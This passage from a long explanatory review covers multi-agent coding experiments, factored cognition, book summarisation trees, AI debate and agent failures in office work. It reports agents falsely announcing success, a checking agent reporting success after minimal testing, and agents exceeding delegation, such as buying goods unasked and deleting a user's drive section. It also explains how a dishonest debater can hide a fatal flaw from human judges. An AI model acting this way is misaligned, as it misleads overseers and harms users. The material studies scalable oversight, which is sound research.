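The coordinating agents appear to have been three times as efficient, but they could search anywhere, and about half the flaws they found were outside the core directories where the other agents had to look. They used roughly 200,000 tokens per flaw if we count only the flaws inside those directories but include the tokens spent searching elsewhere. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, and the remaining difference means little because one method's figure is based on only 21 flaws.

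Much of the gain may therefore have come from the freedom to look where flaws were easy to find, rather than from the forum. A run in which agents could search everywhere but not talk to each other would help separate the two explanations, but Anthropic reports no such run. The coordinating agents did build their own tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, which probably helped.

Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The agents with assigned places found nine that the much larger search had missed, so it can be worth assigning agents to places that none of them would choose to search.

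### Eighty agents and a bad game

Anthropic's second test gave the agents work that did depend on each other's. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game with an open world, playable in a web browser. They had a forum and a shared repository, the place where a team keeps its code. Anthropic tried three prompts:

- The basic prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
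- Another specified the teams, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- The last made one agent the CEO and told the others to take assignments from it.

The prompts made little difference. Every game was bad, with a baffling interface and a steep learning curve, and none ran at a speed that suited a human player.

The five models differed in how much of their work reached the shared game. A programmer submits a change as a pull request, which takes effect when somebody merges it into the main version. The share of pull requests that agents merged fell as the groups grew from 10 to 80 agents, and it fell steeply for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged very few. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them.

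Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This separation may fit Parnas's advice on dividing software, but Anthropic describes these agents as hardly working together at all. Only Sonnet 5 merged a large share of its changes while its agents also worked on the same files, and its game was no good either. A merged change fits the rest of the code but doesn't necessarily make the game enjoyable, and the agents had no test for that.

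Copies of one model also tend to pick the same task. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work named "mvp-game-loop". Human programmers would be unlikely to do this because they have different habits and interests. Agents that choose their own work may need an artificial source of variety, or an orchestrator that assigns them different tasks.

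### A compiler and one giant task

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes another Anthropic project, in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working compiler without an orchestrator. A compiler is a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor. The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000 in model fees.

Each agent chose the "next most obvious" problem and claimed it by adding a text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second pick another. When an agent finished, it merged its changes with everyone else's and removed the file.

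This worked well while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each agent could take a different one. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent worked on getting it to compile a different small open-source program. Then the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and got stuck. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes. The kernel consists of many files, but the agents' only test was whether the whole kernel worked, so the first bug hid all the others.

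Carlini made the task divisible by using GCC, an established compiler that already handled the kernel. In his new test, GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and the agents' compiler compiled a random selection. If the resulting kernel worked, the selection was fine, but if it failed, the agent could hand some of the files back to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the fault. With 1,000 suspect files and one faulty result, halving the selection each time takes about ten attempts. Because each agent started with a different selection, the agents found different bugs and could fix them at the same time.

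The kernel was nearly, but not completely, decomposable for this purpose, because some pairs of files worked separately but failed together. Testing files one at a time would never reveal these failures, and testing every pair among 1,000 files would take 499,500 tests. The agents also needed delta debugging, which searches for the smallest combination of files that still fails.

The finished compiler has 100,000 lines and can build Linux for three kinds of processor. It still relies on GCC for one early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produces run more slowly than GCC's, even when GCC's optimisations are turned off. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reports that Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, was generally impressed when he reviewed the code. Towards the end of the project, however, new features and fixes frequently broke existing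 ones, and Carlini tried and failed to get past several of the compiler's limitations.

The agents picked the tasks, but Carlini supplied the means of dividing them, and he spent most of his effort on the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The kernel trick also needs a working version of what the agents are trying to build. An agent testing a shop's prices has no equivalent of GCC to run the rest of the business correctly.

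### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tried larger groups in early 2026. It wanted agents to build a web browser from scratch. Lin, in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, and again Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, recounts how the company went through several designs:

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a detailed plan | It lost track and kept announcing success |
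| Equal agents that choose tasks from a shared file | Twenty agents did the work of one to three, and they avoided difficult tasks |
| A planner, an executor that leads the workers, and a judge | Everyone waited for the slowest worker, and the plan could not adapt |
| An executor that also does the planning | It had too many jobs, so it stopped at random, did the coding itself or declared the work finished |
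| Planners that can start further planners, with separate workers | Cursor kept this design |

The second design resembles Carlini's, which worked. A likely reason for the different results is that Cursor's agents had to lock one shared file before updating it, so they spent most of their time waiting. Carlini's agents locked individual tasks, so an agent that found one taken could move on to another. His agents could also use failing tests to see what needed doing, while no agent in Cursor's group took responsibility for the hard parts of the browser.

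In the final design, a planner at the top is responsible for the whole goal and writes no code. It can give part of the goal to another planner, which can divide that part again. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a report that includes concerns, unexpected findings and any departures from the instructions. The planner can then change its plan without waiting for the other workers.

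Cursor also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers had to go through it and it became a bottleneck. Requiring every change to be free of errors caused worse problems. One small mistake could stop the whole group, and many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. Cursor instead accepted a small, steady number of errors, which agents usually fixed soon afterwards. Lin suggests a final clean-up before release.

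The system ran for a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. That is good evidence that hundreds of agents can keep working on one program, but the amount of code is a poor measure of the result. Lin says Cursor never intended the browser for outside use. An early version didn't support JavaScript, and its architecture could not be extended into a full browser. Lin blames the original instructions. In Parnas's terms, nobody had planned for a change that was almost certain. A later run split the code into many self-contained packages. The agents then did several times as much work, largely because they spent less time waiting for the code to compile.

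### When two planners design the same thing

Lin told Willison in an interview that most changes to the browser caused no merge conflicts, because the system divided the work well. The same kind of division did much worse in a later trial. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Cursor had its old system and a new one rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program. The agents got the 835-page manual but not the original code, the tests or internet access.

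After four hours, the new system passed between 73% and 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one between 11% and 77%. Every version of the new system eventually reached 100%. With the model Grok 4.5, the two systems behaved very differently:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Changes saved in two hours | 68,000 | about 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | over 70,000 | under 1,000 |
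| Conflicts in the most disputed file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate packages | 54, three of them for SQL | 9 |

Cursor says its new system can save around 1,000 changes per second at its peak. Here it made only about 1,000 changes in two hours, but it got further than the old system, whose activity was mostly wasted.

Part of the trouble was what Cursor calls split-brain design, in which two planners unknowingly work on the same idea and implement it differently. The three packages for SQL, the database query language, are an example. Each planner may have divided its own part of the project sensibly, but none could see that another part contained the same thing. In the new system, planners record their decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision links to it, and the software checks the link. Agents may also change code outside their own area when they need to, and a neutral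 agent settles conflicts.

The division also affected the amount of code. With Claude Fable 5 as the planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, for the workers, the old system wrote 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one wrote 9,908. With Opus 4.8 as the planner, the whole run cost $1,339, of which the workers cost $411, so planning accounted for about two thirds of the cost but only a small share of the tokens. Fable 5 used fewer tokens for planning, but its workers then needed far more, apparently because it had planned less, and the run cost $2,234.

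These runs compare one large group of agents with another, so they don't show how far a single agent would have got with the same manual and budget.

### The case for one agent

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, argued against dividing work among multiple agents in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (2025). Its example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes. An orchestrator asks one subagent for the background and pipes and another for the bird. The first produces scenery in the style of Super Mario, and the second makes a bird that looks and moves wrong. Both subagents roughly follow their instructions, but the orchestrator has to combine two pieces that don't fit together.

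Sending both subagents the original request would help with this example, but not enough in general. Every action involves small decisions that nobody thought to mention, such as the style of the drawing or the speed of the scrolling. If two agents make these decisions separately, their choices can conflict. Cognition therefore recommends that one agent do the subtasks in order, so that it can see everything it decided earlier. When the history gets too long, another model can condense it. The work takes longer this way, and the condensed history can leave out something important.

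Anthropic found a similar loss of information among agents that could talk freely. It divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents. The facts they all had supported the wrong choice, and they could find the right one only by sharing the facts that each had been given alone. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Anthropic designed this test to be hard for groups, so it doesn't show how often such decisions come up in software projects, but it does show that a forum can't reliably replace a shared context.

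The second argument is that multiple agents use more tokens. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, they typically use 3 to 10 times as many as one agent on an equivalent task, because they repeat background information, exchange messages and summarise results. In one experiment, Anthropic gave separate agents the roles of planner, implementer, tester and reviewer, and they spent more tokens on coordination than on the work. Dividing the team by stages of the work repeats the mistake Parnas described. The agent testing a feature lacks the reasoning behind the implementer's choices. Anthropic recommends that the agent that writes a feature also write its tests.

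Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) goes further and advises companies to merge many of their subagents into one agent. Companies often copy their organisation chart by giving each department its own subagent. In several deployments, a single agent that loaded instructions only when it needed them often gave better results, at a lower cost and with less delay. Cornelißen's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that one customer measured about twice the speed of its earlier system. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, so outsiders can't check the comparisons. Still, Anthropic charges for tokens, so advising customers on how to use fewer seems to go against its financial interest.

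### When to use one agent and when to use many

Cognition's argument is most convincing when important decisions haven't been made yet. The agents drawing the bird and the pipes needed a common style, and nobody had chosen one. A single agent also works better if the work fits comfortably in its context window, or if each step depends on the details of the last. A subagent fixing half of a bug usually has to learn nearly everything the agent fixing the other half knows.

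Using many agents makes sense when they can work for a long time without needing to know the details of each other's work. The search for flaws met this condition from the start. The compiler project met it while there were separate tests to fix, stopped meeting it when the agents reached the kernel, and met it again after Carlini brought in GCC. The kernel still had the same number of files, but an agent could now tell whether its own part worked while the other parts were still broken.

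Anthropic still recommends subagents when a single agent's context fills with material that degrades its work, when tasks can run in parallel and their contexts can be discarded afterwards, or when one agent has too many tools or conflicting instructions. It also considers a separate agent well suited to checking code, since that agent can run the tests without knowing how the code was written. Without precise instructions, however, the checking agent may run only one or two tests and report success.

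Even when a project is divided well, one agent may discover something that matters to another's work. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a subagent that finds a flaw in how a program checks passwords while another reviews the program's overall design. The flaw affects the design review, but the second subagent learns of it only if the orchestrator notices the connection and passes the finding on. The agents could instead share their notes directly, but they may then keep responding to each other without making progress, so Anthropic advises setting a time limit or another stopping rule.

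A project may need a single agent at one stage and several at another. In the shop example, one agent should choose the product, the price and the budget, since each depends on the others. One subagent can then build the page while another writes to suppliers, and their briefs need little more than those three decisions. If a supplier then raises its price, a single agent should reconsider the decisions.

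## Summarising books in pieces: whether a person can check the tree

Agents that build a compiler can test whether it works. A research report or business plan usually has no such test, so a person has to judge it, and it may rest on more work than anyone has time to read. One proposed solution is to have people check the task tree piece by piece. If a hard question splits into parts that are each easy to judge, people could judge the parts separately and trust the whole, even though no one person has examined all of it. Factored cognition is the idea that complex thinking can be divided this way among people or models that each see only a small part.

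### Training on a growing tree

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a training method based on this idea, called iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks that are too complicated for a person to evaluate directly. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Train a model to imitate a person answering small questions.
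2. Give the person a harder question. She splits it, passes the sub-questions to the model and combines the answers.
3. Train a new model to imitate the person and the first model working together.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the new model as the helper.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) for a person who answers questions with access to a model *M*. Each new model learns to imitate Amp(*M*), where *M* is the previous model. The researcher Beth Barnes said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that the second model imitates a tree with two levels, and that repeating the process produces a model that imitates a very large tree. If the person asks five sub-questions each time, the tree has about 2.4 million copies of her after ten rounds (1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5⁹), although the real person only ever asks five questions and combines five answers at a time.

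Christiano and colleagues tested the method in algorithmic environments, which provide little evidence about whether people can divide questions in ordinary language.

### Two hundred summaries per book

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, tried a version of this at OpenAI. Their models belonged to the GPT-3 family and could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, while the books used for training, mostly novels, averaged over 100,000 words. The system summarised a book in four steps:

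1. Software cut the book into about 200 sections of around 600 tokens each.
2. The model summarised each section. It also saw as many of the preceding summaries as would fit.
3. Software joined 10 to 13 of these summaries at a time, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries.
4. The process continued, usually for two more levels, until there was one summary of the whole book.

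People provided training data for single nodes of this tree, either by writing a summary or by choosing the better of two that the model had written. A second model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained the first model to write summaries that the second rated highly. Reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one task in the tree.

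Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. They were also rated lower than the summaries at any single node.

This gap matters for factored cognition because it means people can approve each piece of work and still get a poor result. During training, they compared each summary only with the text it summarised. If the summary of one section named the wrong murderer, the summary above it could repeat the mistake and still deserve full marks.

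Some mistakes began at the bottom of the tree. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for her hand in marriage. A person who read only that passage might well have accepted the summary.

Other information was lost as the summaries were combined. Small signs of growing love or resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if together they are a main theme of the book. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he had been president. The most frequent complaint was that the model confused characters and their actions. Wu and colleagues think joining the summaries probably made this worse.

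The tree does make some checks easier. A reader who doubts a single fact in the final summary can trace it down through the levels to the original passage. But an omission leaves nothing to trace, so a reader still has to know the book to notice a missing theme.

Wu and colleagues considered letting people consult the original text whenever a summary looked confusing. They decided against it because the models couldn't take in enough text to do the same, and because it would have made people's work harder. They also say that a model, rather than fixed software, could learn where to divide a book, but doubt that this would solve every problem. All six nonfiction books were among the eleven highest rated, possibly because their chapters depend less on small clues in earlier ones.

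### One step per judge

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested factored cognition using only human participants, who judged short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each argument was a tree with at most two levels, in which subclaims supported the main claim and quotations from the review supported the subclaims.

Each step went to a participant who could not see the other steps. Suppose the claim is that a reviewer recommends a film, and one subclaim is that she enjoyed the ending. One participant judges how likely she is to recommend the film if she enjoyed the ending. Another sees a quotation and judges whether it shows that she enjoyed the ending.

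Combining these judgements exposed some of the invalid arguments, because the arguments for false claims contained steps that people found implausible. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the trees were small and anyone could have checked the claims by reading the review.

### Separate contexts for a model

Models can also divide a question and write down how they answered each part. But checking those steps is useful only if they reflect how the model reached its answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) compared three methods at Anthropic in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. One test question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore.

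- **Chain of thought:** the model reasons step by step and then answers.
- **Chain-of-thought decomposition:** the model writes sub-questions and answers them, all in the same context.
- **Factored decomposition:** the model writes sub-questions, and separate calls answer them without seeing the original question. One call answers that The Shins formed in 1996, and another that Paramore formed in 2004. The model then combines the answers or asks more questions.

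They ran each method on 1,200 multiple-choice questions and tested faithfulness in several ways. In one test, they had the model insert a mistake into a step and continue reasoning from there. If the final answer stayed the same, the model had probably not relied on that reasoning. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer. If the model followed the suggestion without mentioning it, its written reasoning had left out the real cause of its answer.

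| Method | Correct answers | Answers that changed after an inserted mistake | Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Chain-of-thought decomposition | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Factored decomposition | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

When the model wrote its sub-questions in one context, it relied more on its steps but was also more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Using a separate context for each sub-question increased its reliance on the steps and made it less likely to follow the suggestion. A call containing only "When was the band The Shins formed?" doesn't show the model which answer the user prefers.

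Separate contexts also reduce accuracy. With worked examples but no written reasoning, the model got 79.7% right. Chain of thought raised this by 6.3 percentage points, while factored decomposition raised it by only 2.1. Sometimes the model wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and repeated the sub-question.

When reasoning is faithful, the answer depends on the steps, so mistakes in the steps carry over into the answer. This makes checking each step both more useful and more necessary. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did not test whether people would find the mistakes. They also had no direct way to see how the model had reached its answers, and they used only one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

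### Letting the model divide the text

In the book experiment, software chose the sections, and each level worked from the summaries below it. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that lets the model choose how to divide the text and return to the original at any time. The system stores the text outside the model's context window, as a variable in a Python program. At first, the model sees little more than the text's length and opening. It then writes code that searches the text, cuts it up and calls a model on the pieces. The answers go into further variables, so the main model doesn't have to read them all.

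The table shows scores for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5-mini used for the additional calls. If there is more than one level, a call on a piece of the text can split that piece again.

| Task | Length in tokens | GPT-5 alone | Code but no extra calls | One level of calls | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions from 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0 (too long) | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
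| Use nearly every line of a text | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Compare nearly every pair of entries | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

For the document questions, most of the gain came from storing the text outside the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, scored 94.0 with the documents in a file. Dividing the work among calls mattered more when the answer depended on nearly the whole text.

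More levels did not help every model. Qwen3-Coder's score on the task that uses every line fell from 48.0 with one level to 32.0 with three. Its code often contained syntax errors, and the extra levels gave it more chances to make them.

Zhang and colleagues later tried the method on long reasoning problems with parts that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% alone, 50.6% with the recursive method and 65.6% when also given hints about how to divide the problems. In mathematics, it scored 26.0% alone, 5.6% with the recursive method and 32.0% with the hints, so the model's own way of dividing the problems was much worse than not dividing them.

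*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), like the crafting experiments, trains models to use recursion. Its models solve each subproblem in a separate context and return only the answer.

These tests measure whether the models get the right answers, not whether people can check the trees. Checking a tree could take a long time. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 124,750 pairs in a list of 500 entries would need about 350 hours. People would have to check a sample instead, which would help them find common mistakes but could easily miss a single mistake that ruins the result.

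### Arguments with a hidden flaw

AI debate is meant to find the fatal mistake without checking everything. One model argues for an answer, and another disputes a step in the argument. They then debate that step, narrowing the disagreement until it is small enough for a person to settle. If each step splits into two, twenty rounds are enough to pick out one step among a million.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a code reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value and the programmer defends it. After a few rounds, they disagree only about which version of a library is installed, which a person can quickly look up. This approach works only if the reviewer can find the flaw.

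*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people debated physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. A dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even for an opponent who knew the conclusion was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem.

Suppose a debater claims that 8,633 is prime. If it isn't, it must have a divisor between 2 and 92, because 93² is greater than 8,633. The debater therefore splits the claim into four parts:

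- No number from 2 to 24 divides it.
- No number from 25 to 47 divides it.
- No number from 48 to 70 divides it.
- No number from 71 to 92 divides it.

The split is complete, and the first three parts are true. The last is false because 8,633 = 89 × 97.

Anyone with a calculator can find this mistake. But for some numbers with hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that a divisor exists even though no known method can find it in a reasonable time. Both debaters then know that one part of the claim is false, but not which part. After ten rounds of splitting into four, there are about a million ranges, and only one contains the divisor. An opponent who has to attack one range will almost certainly choose one where the claim is true.

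Barnes and Christiano acknowledge that a judge might learn to distrust this particular kind of argument, so they also describe a general method. To defend a false claim *F*, a debater picks a statement *A* that has a 50% chance of being true, and argues for both "*A*" and "if *A*, then *F*". The first part is wrong if *A* is false, and the second is wrong if *A* is true, because *F* is false. The debater can split both parts again with two more such statements, *B* and *C*. In the table, ⇒ means "if … then", and such a step is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false.

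| What happens to be true | The only false step |
|---|---|
| *A* is false, *B* is true | *B* ⇒ *A* |
| *A* and *B* are false | (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A* |
| *A* and *C* are true | *C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |
| *A* is true, *C* is false | (*C* ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*)) ⇒ (*A* ⇒ *F*) |

Each step has a one-in-four chance of being the false one. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, one of which is false. A judge who checks 50 of them at random has about a 5% chance of finding it. Voting, as in the million-step puzzle, wouldn't help, because it works only if the model usually gets each step right.

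Judges can't reject every long argument that one mistake would ruin, because many correct arguments are like this too. A dishonest opponent can always say there must be a mistake somewhere. In the physics debates, two honest arguments had around 30 steps each before the debaters had worked out even half of the tree. An expert may also have good reason, from long experience, to trust an answer but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

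Barnes and Christiano believe the problem may also limit iterated amplification. A reply under their post explains that a tree may contain sub-questions the model can't answer, and that people can't always recognise such a tree without going through all of it. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that only many flaws could overturn it.

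### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability as too high, too low or about right. The two models repeat this process on the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

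For a simplified version with one round, take the four ranges again, but with a number too large to factor. The estimator knows that exactly one part is false, so it gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover says that an estimate is too low, it gains 0.25 if the part is true and loses 0.75 if it is false. On average, this gives

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

So a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is gains nothing from hiding it. If the number is prime and the prover knows it, all four parts are true, and the prover gains 0.25 every time from the same estimates. The estimator therefore loses if it doubts a correct argument without good reason. In the full version, the prover can also gain by showing that the estimates for the parts don't fit the estimate for the whole.

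Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using vastly more computation. An honest prover can also win against any estimator, provided it can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable. Stability means that small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole:

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε

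ε is the largest probability that any one part is wrong, and a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those positive studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. But if an argument needs all ten of its parts to be true, ρ is 10. If each part has a 10% chance of being wrong, it can then be certain that one of them is false, and the prover gains little by correcting any single estimate.

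The number of debates needed before training gives a useful signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts, so each split has to have few parts.

The new rules therefore reject some correct arguments, in particular those that depend on every detail, such as many mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the rules give no way to distinguish these arguments from false ones. They suggest that software could check the mathematical parts, while debate is used for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. A plan for a shop may fall between the two, because evidence of demand can come from many customers, but the shop still needs both stock and a way to take payments.

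The work is entirely theoretical. An earlier version had an error in its main theorem, which three of the researchers found and fixed. The proof shows that a good estimator exists by constructing one using the true answers, which nobody has in a real debate. It is unknown whether training would produce such an estimator. The guarantees hold only on average, so a judge can still be wrong about a particular question.

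The proof assumes that the person's judgement in the last round is correct, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors to future work. Someone who sees only the passage from *Pride and Prejudice* could easily judge that the request was for marriage, and the debate would then reward the model that agreed with them.

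## Office tasks: subtasks that succeed and defeat the goal

As with the book summaries, a person can approve every step of an agent's work and still get a poor result. This happens easily in office work, where the requirements are spread across contracts, spreadsheets and colleagues. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, give the example of a company deciding which software subscriptions to renew, renegotiate or cancel.

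### A subscription review

The request is too broad to act on, so the agent has to split it:

1. Find the contracts and the spreadsheet that tracks spending.
2. Work out the criteria, such as the budget target, the lowest acceptable usage and the notice periods.
3. List the active subscriptions and their renewal dates.
4. Get usage data for each tool.
5. Convert the prices to a comparable form.
6. Match spending with usage, and flag tools that few people use or that duplicate others.
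7. Look into exceptions, such as a rarely used tool that supports a critical integration (a link through which one program uses another).
8. Recommend what to do with each subscription.

Most of these subtasks split further. Getting usage data, for example, means finding each tool's dashboard, exporting its reports, handling tools that offer no export, and merging the results.

Suppose the company has to save $1,000 a year, and hardly anyone logs in to a tool that costs $1,200 a year. The agent cancels the tool and meets the target, but another tool, which the company wants to keep, gets its data through the cancelled one and stops working. The agent had the price, the number of logins and the total right. In the three-block puzzle, a planner could notice that it had undone a subgoal because the subgoal was on its list, but this agent has "keep the integration working" on its list only if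 it has found the integration.

The fifth subtask can cause trouble too. Some suppliers bill monthly and others yearly, so the agent converts everything to a monthly cost, and $1,200 a year becomes $100 a month. The conversion is correct and makes the tools easier to compare, but it hides that one annual contract renews automatically next week. A manager who reads the comparison in two weeks will already have paid for another year, even if the agent recommends cancelling.

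Ritchie and colleagues made up this review as an illustration. To show the scale of such work, they also reconstructed the task tree of an office task an agent had completed. The tree had 53 goals, 29 of them leaves, on up to ten levels, although the agent made only 42 tool calls.

### Four kinds of breakdown

Ritchie and colleagues distinguish four abilities that an agent needs at every level of the tree. The last column gives mistakes that a model made in their tests.

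| Ability | How it breaks down | In the subscription review | In a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming goals | The agent picks the wrong immediate goal | It compares monthly costs and hides the renewal date | It calculated a conversion rate upside down and carried on when the results exceeded 100% |
| Keeping track of the facts | It misses or drops information | It counts only human logins, although other software uses the tool heavily | It discarded spreadsheet cells because they contained formulas, although the report needed their values |
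| Keeping goals stable | A local problem pushes aside a requirement it had understood | It cancels a tool that another tool needs | It ruled out a course as the wrong level, then chose it to fix an overloaded semester |
| Checking | It accepts a partial result as proof | It misses subscriptions that employees pay for by card | It treated a list of 44 books as complete without checking whether it covered the catalogue |

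These categories overlap. If the agent had information about the integration but lost track of it while closing the budget gap, its goal was unstable. If it never found the integration, it was missing a fact. The outcome is the same, but reminding the agent of its goal can help only in the first case.

### Training on office work

Ritchie and colleagues tested whether practice on long office tasks improves these abilities. They trained the model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on 363 tasks that involved documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research, but no programming. The model first learned to imitate 3,000 successful runs by another model, because it rarely got far enough on its own to earn a reward. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of a task's criteria that the final result met.

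| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks held back from training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
| Long tasks with many tools (Toolathlon) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| Calling software functions (BFCL-V4) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| Programming (SWE-Bench Pro) | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The gain in programming is the most interesting, because the office tasks taught the model nothing about particular programs. To explain it, the researchers examined 103 tasks that only the trained model had solved, taken from three of the tests. Claude Opus 4.8 looked for the point where each failed run first went wrong, and the researchers checked its reports against the records. They found that the trained model had improved in all four abilities, in both office work and programming.

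This selection leaves out cases where training made things worse. The trained model solved 77 programming tasks that the original had failed, but its score rose by only about 42 tasks out of 731. So it must have failed about 35 that the original had solved.

Measurements on all 731 tasks are better evidence. The trained model ran formal tests in 73.3% of its runs, compared with 37.5% before training, and repeated less of what it had already read. But Ritchie and colleagues did not measure goal stability across all the tasks, so the evidence that training improves it comes only from selected examples.

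All four authors work at Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers and so benefits if developers conclude that training on office tasks also improves programming. They trained one model once and did not compare the office tasks with an equal amount of programming data. Some of the gain may also come from copying the other model's habits in the first stage.

### Failures that users report

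Two larger studies collected failures from everyday use. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 posts from eight Reddit forums about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user didn't expect. They excluded tasks that were too hard for the agent. A language model found 6,623 failures in 4,367 posts and sorted them into 23 kinds. When the researchers compared a sample with human judgements, about 95% of the model's labels were right, but it had missed about a third of the failures.

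| What the agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Passed a check but missed the purpose | 1.9% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These are shares of reported failures, not of tasks. The 13% could be the same whether agents ignore instructions in one task out of ten or one out of ten thousand. People also tend to post about failures that are unusual or annoying, and most of the forums' users are interested in programming or running their own models.

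Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the shares of failures on Reddit can be misleading. Each user read short scenarios about five of the 23 kinds of failure and said whether they had experienced them. Excessive flattery or apology made up only 1.3% of the failures on Reddit, but 13 of the 16 people asked about it had experienced it. Across all 23 kinds, the Reddit and survey rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.03).

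The survey doesn't give failure rates per task either, and people can only report the failures they notice. Of the 17 participants, 4 reported seeing an agent pass a check while missing the purpose. Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched 3,754 records from two public databases of AI incidents for known agent products and related terms. They then removed duplicates and cases that didn't involve a real failure between an agent and a person, which left 695 incidents. In the largest group, with 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated. For example, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31. In another incident, Google's Antigravity deleted an entire section of the user's drive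 while clearing one project's temporary files.

The databases contain incidents that attracted public attention, so they are even less informative about ordinary use. The definition of an agent is also broad. In 453 of the 695 incidents, a person was involved at each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. Wang and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

### Losing the goal during a subtask

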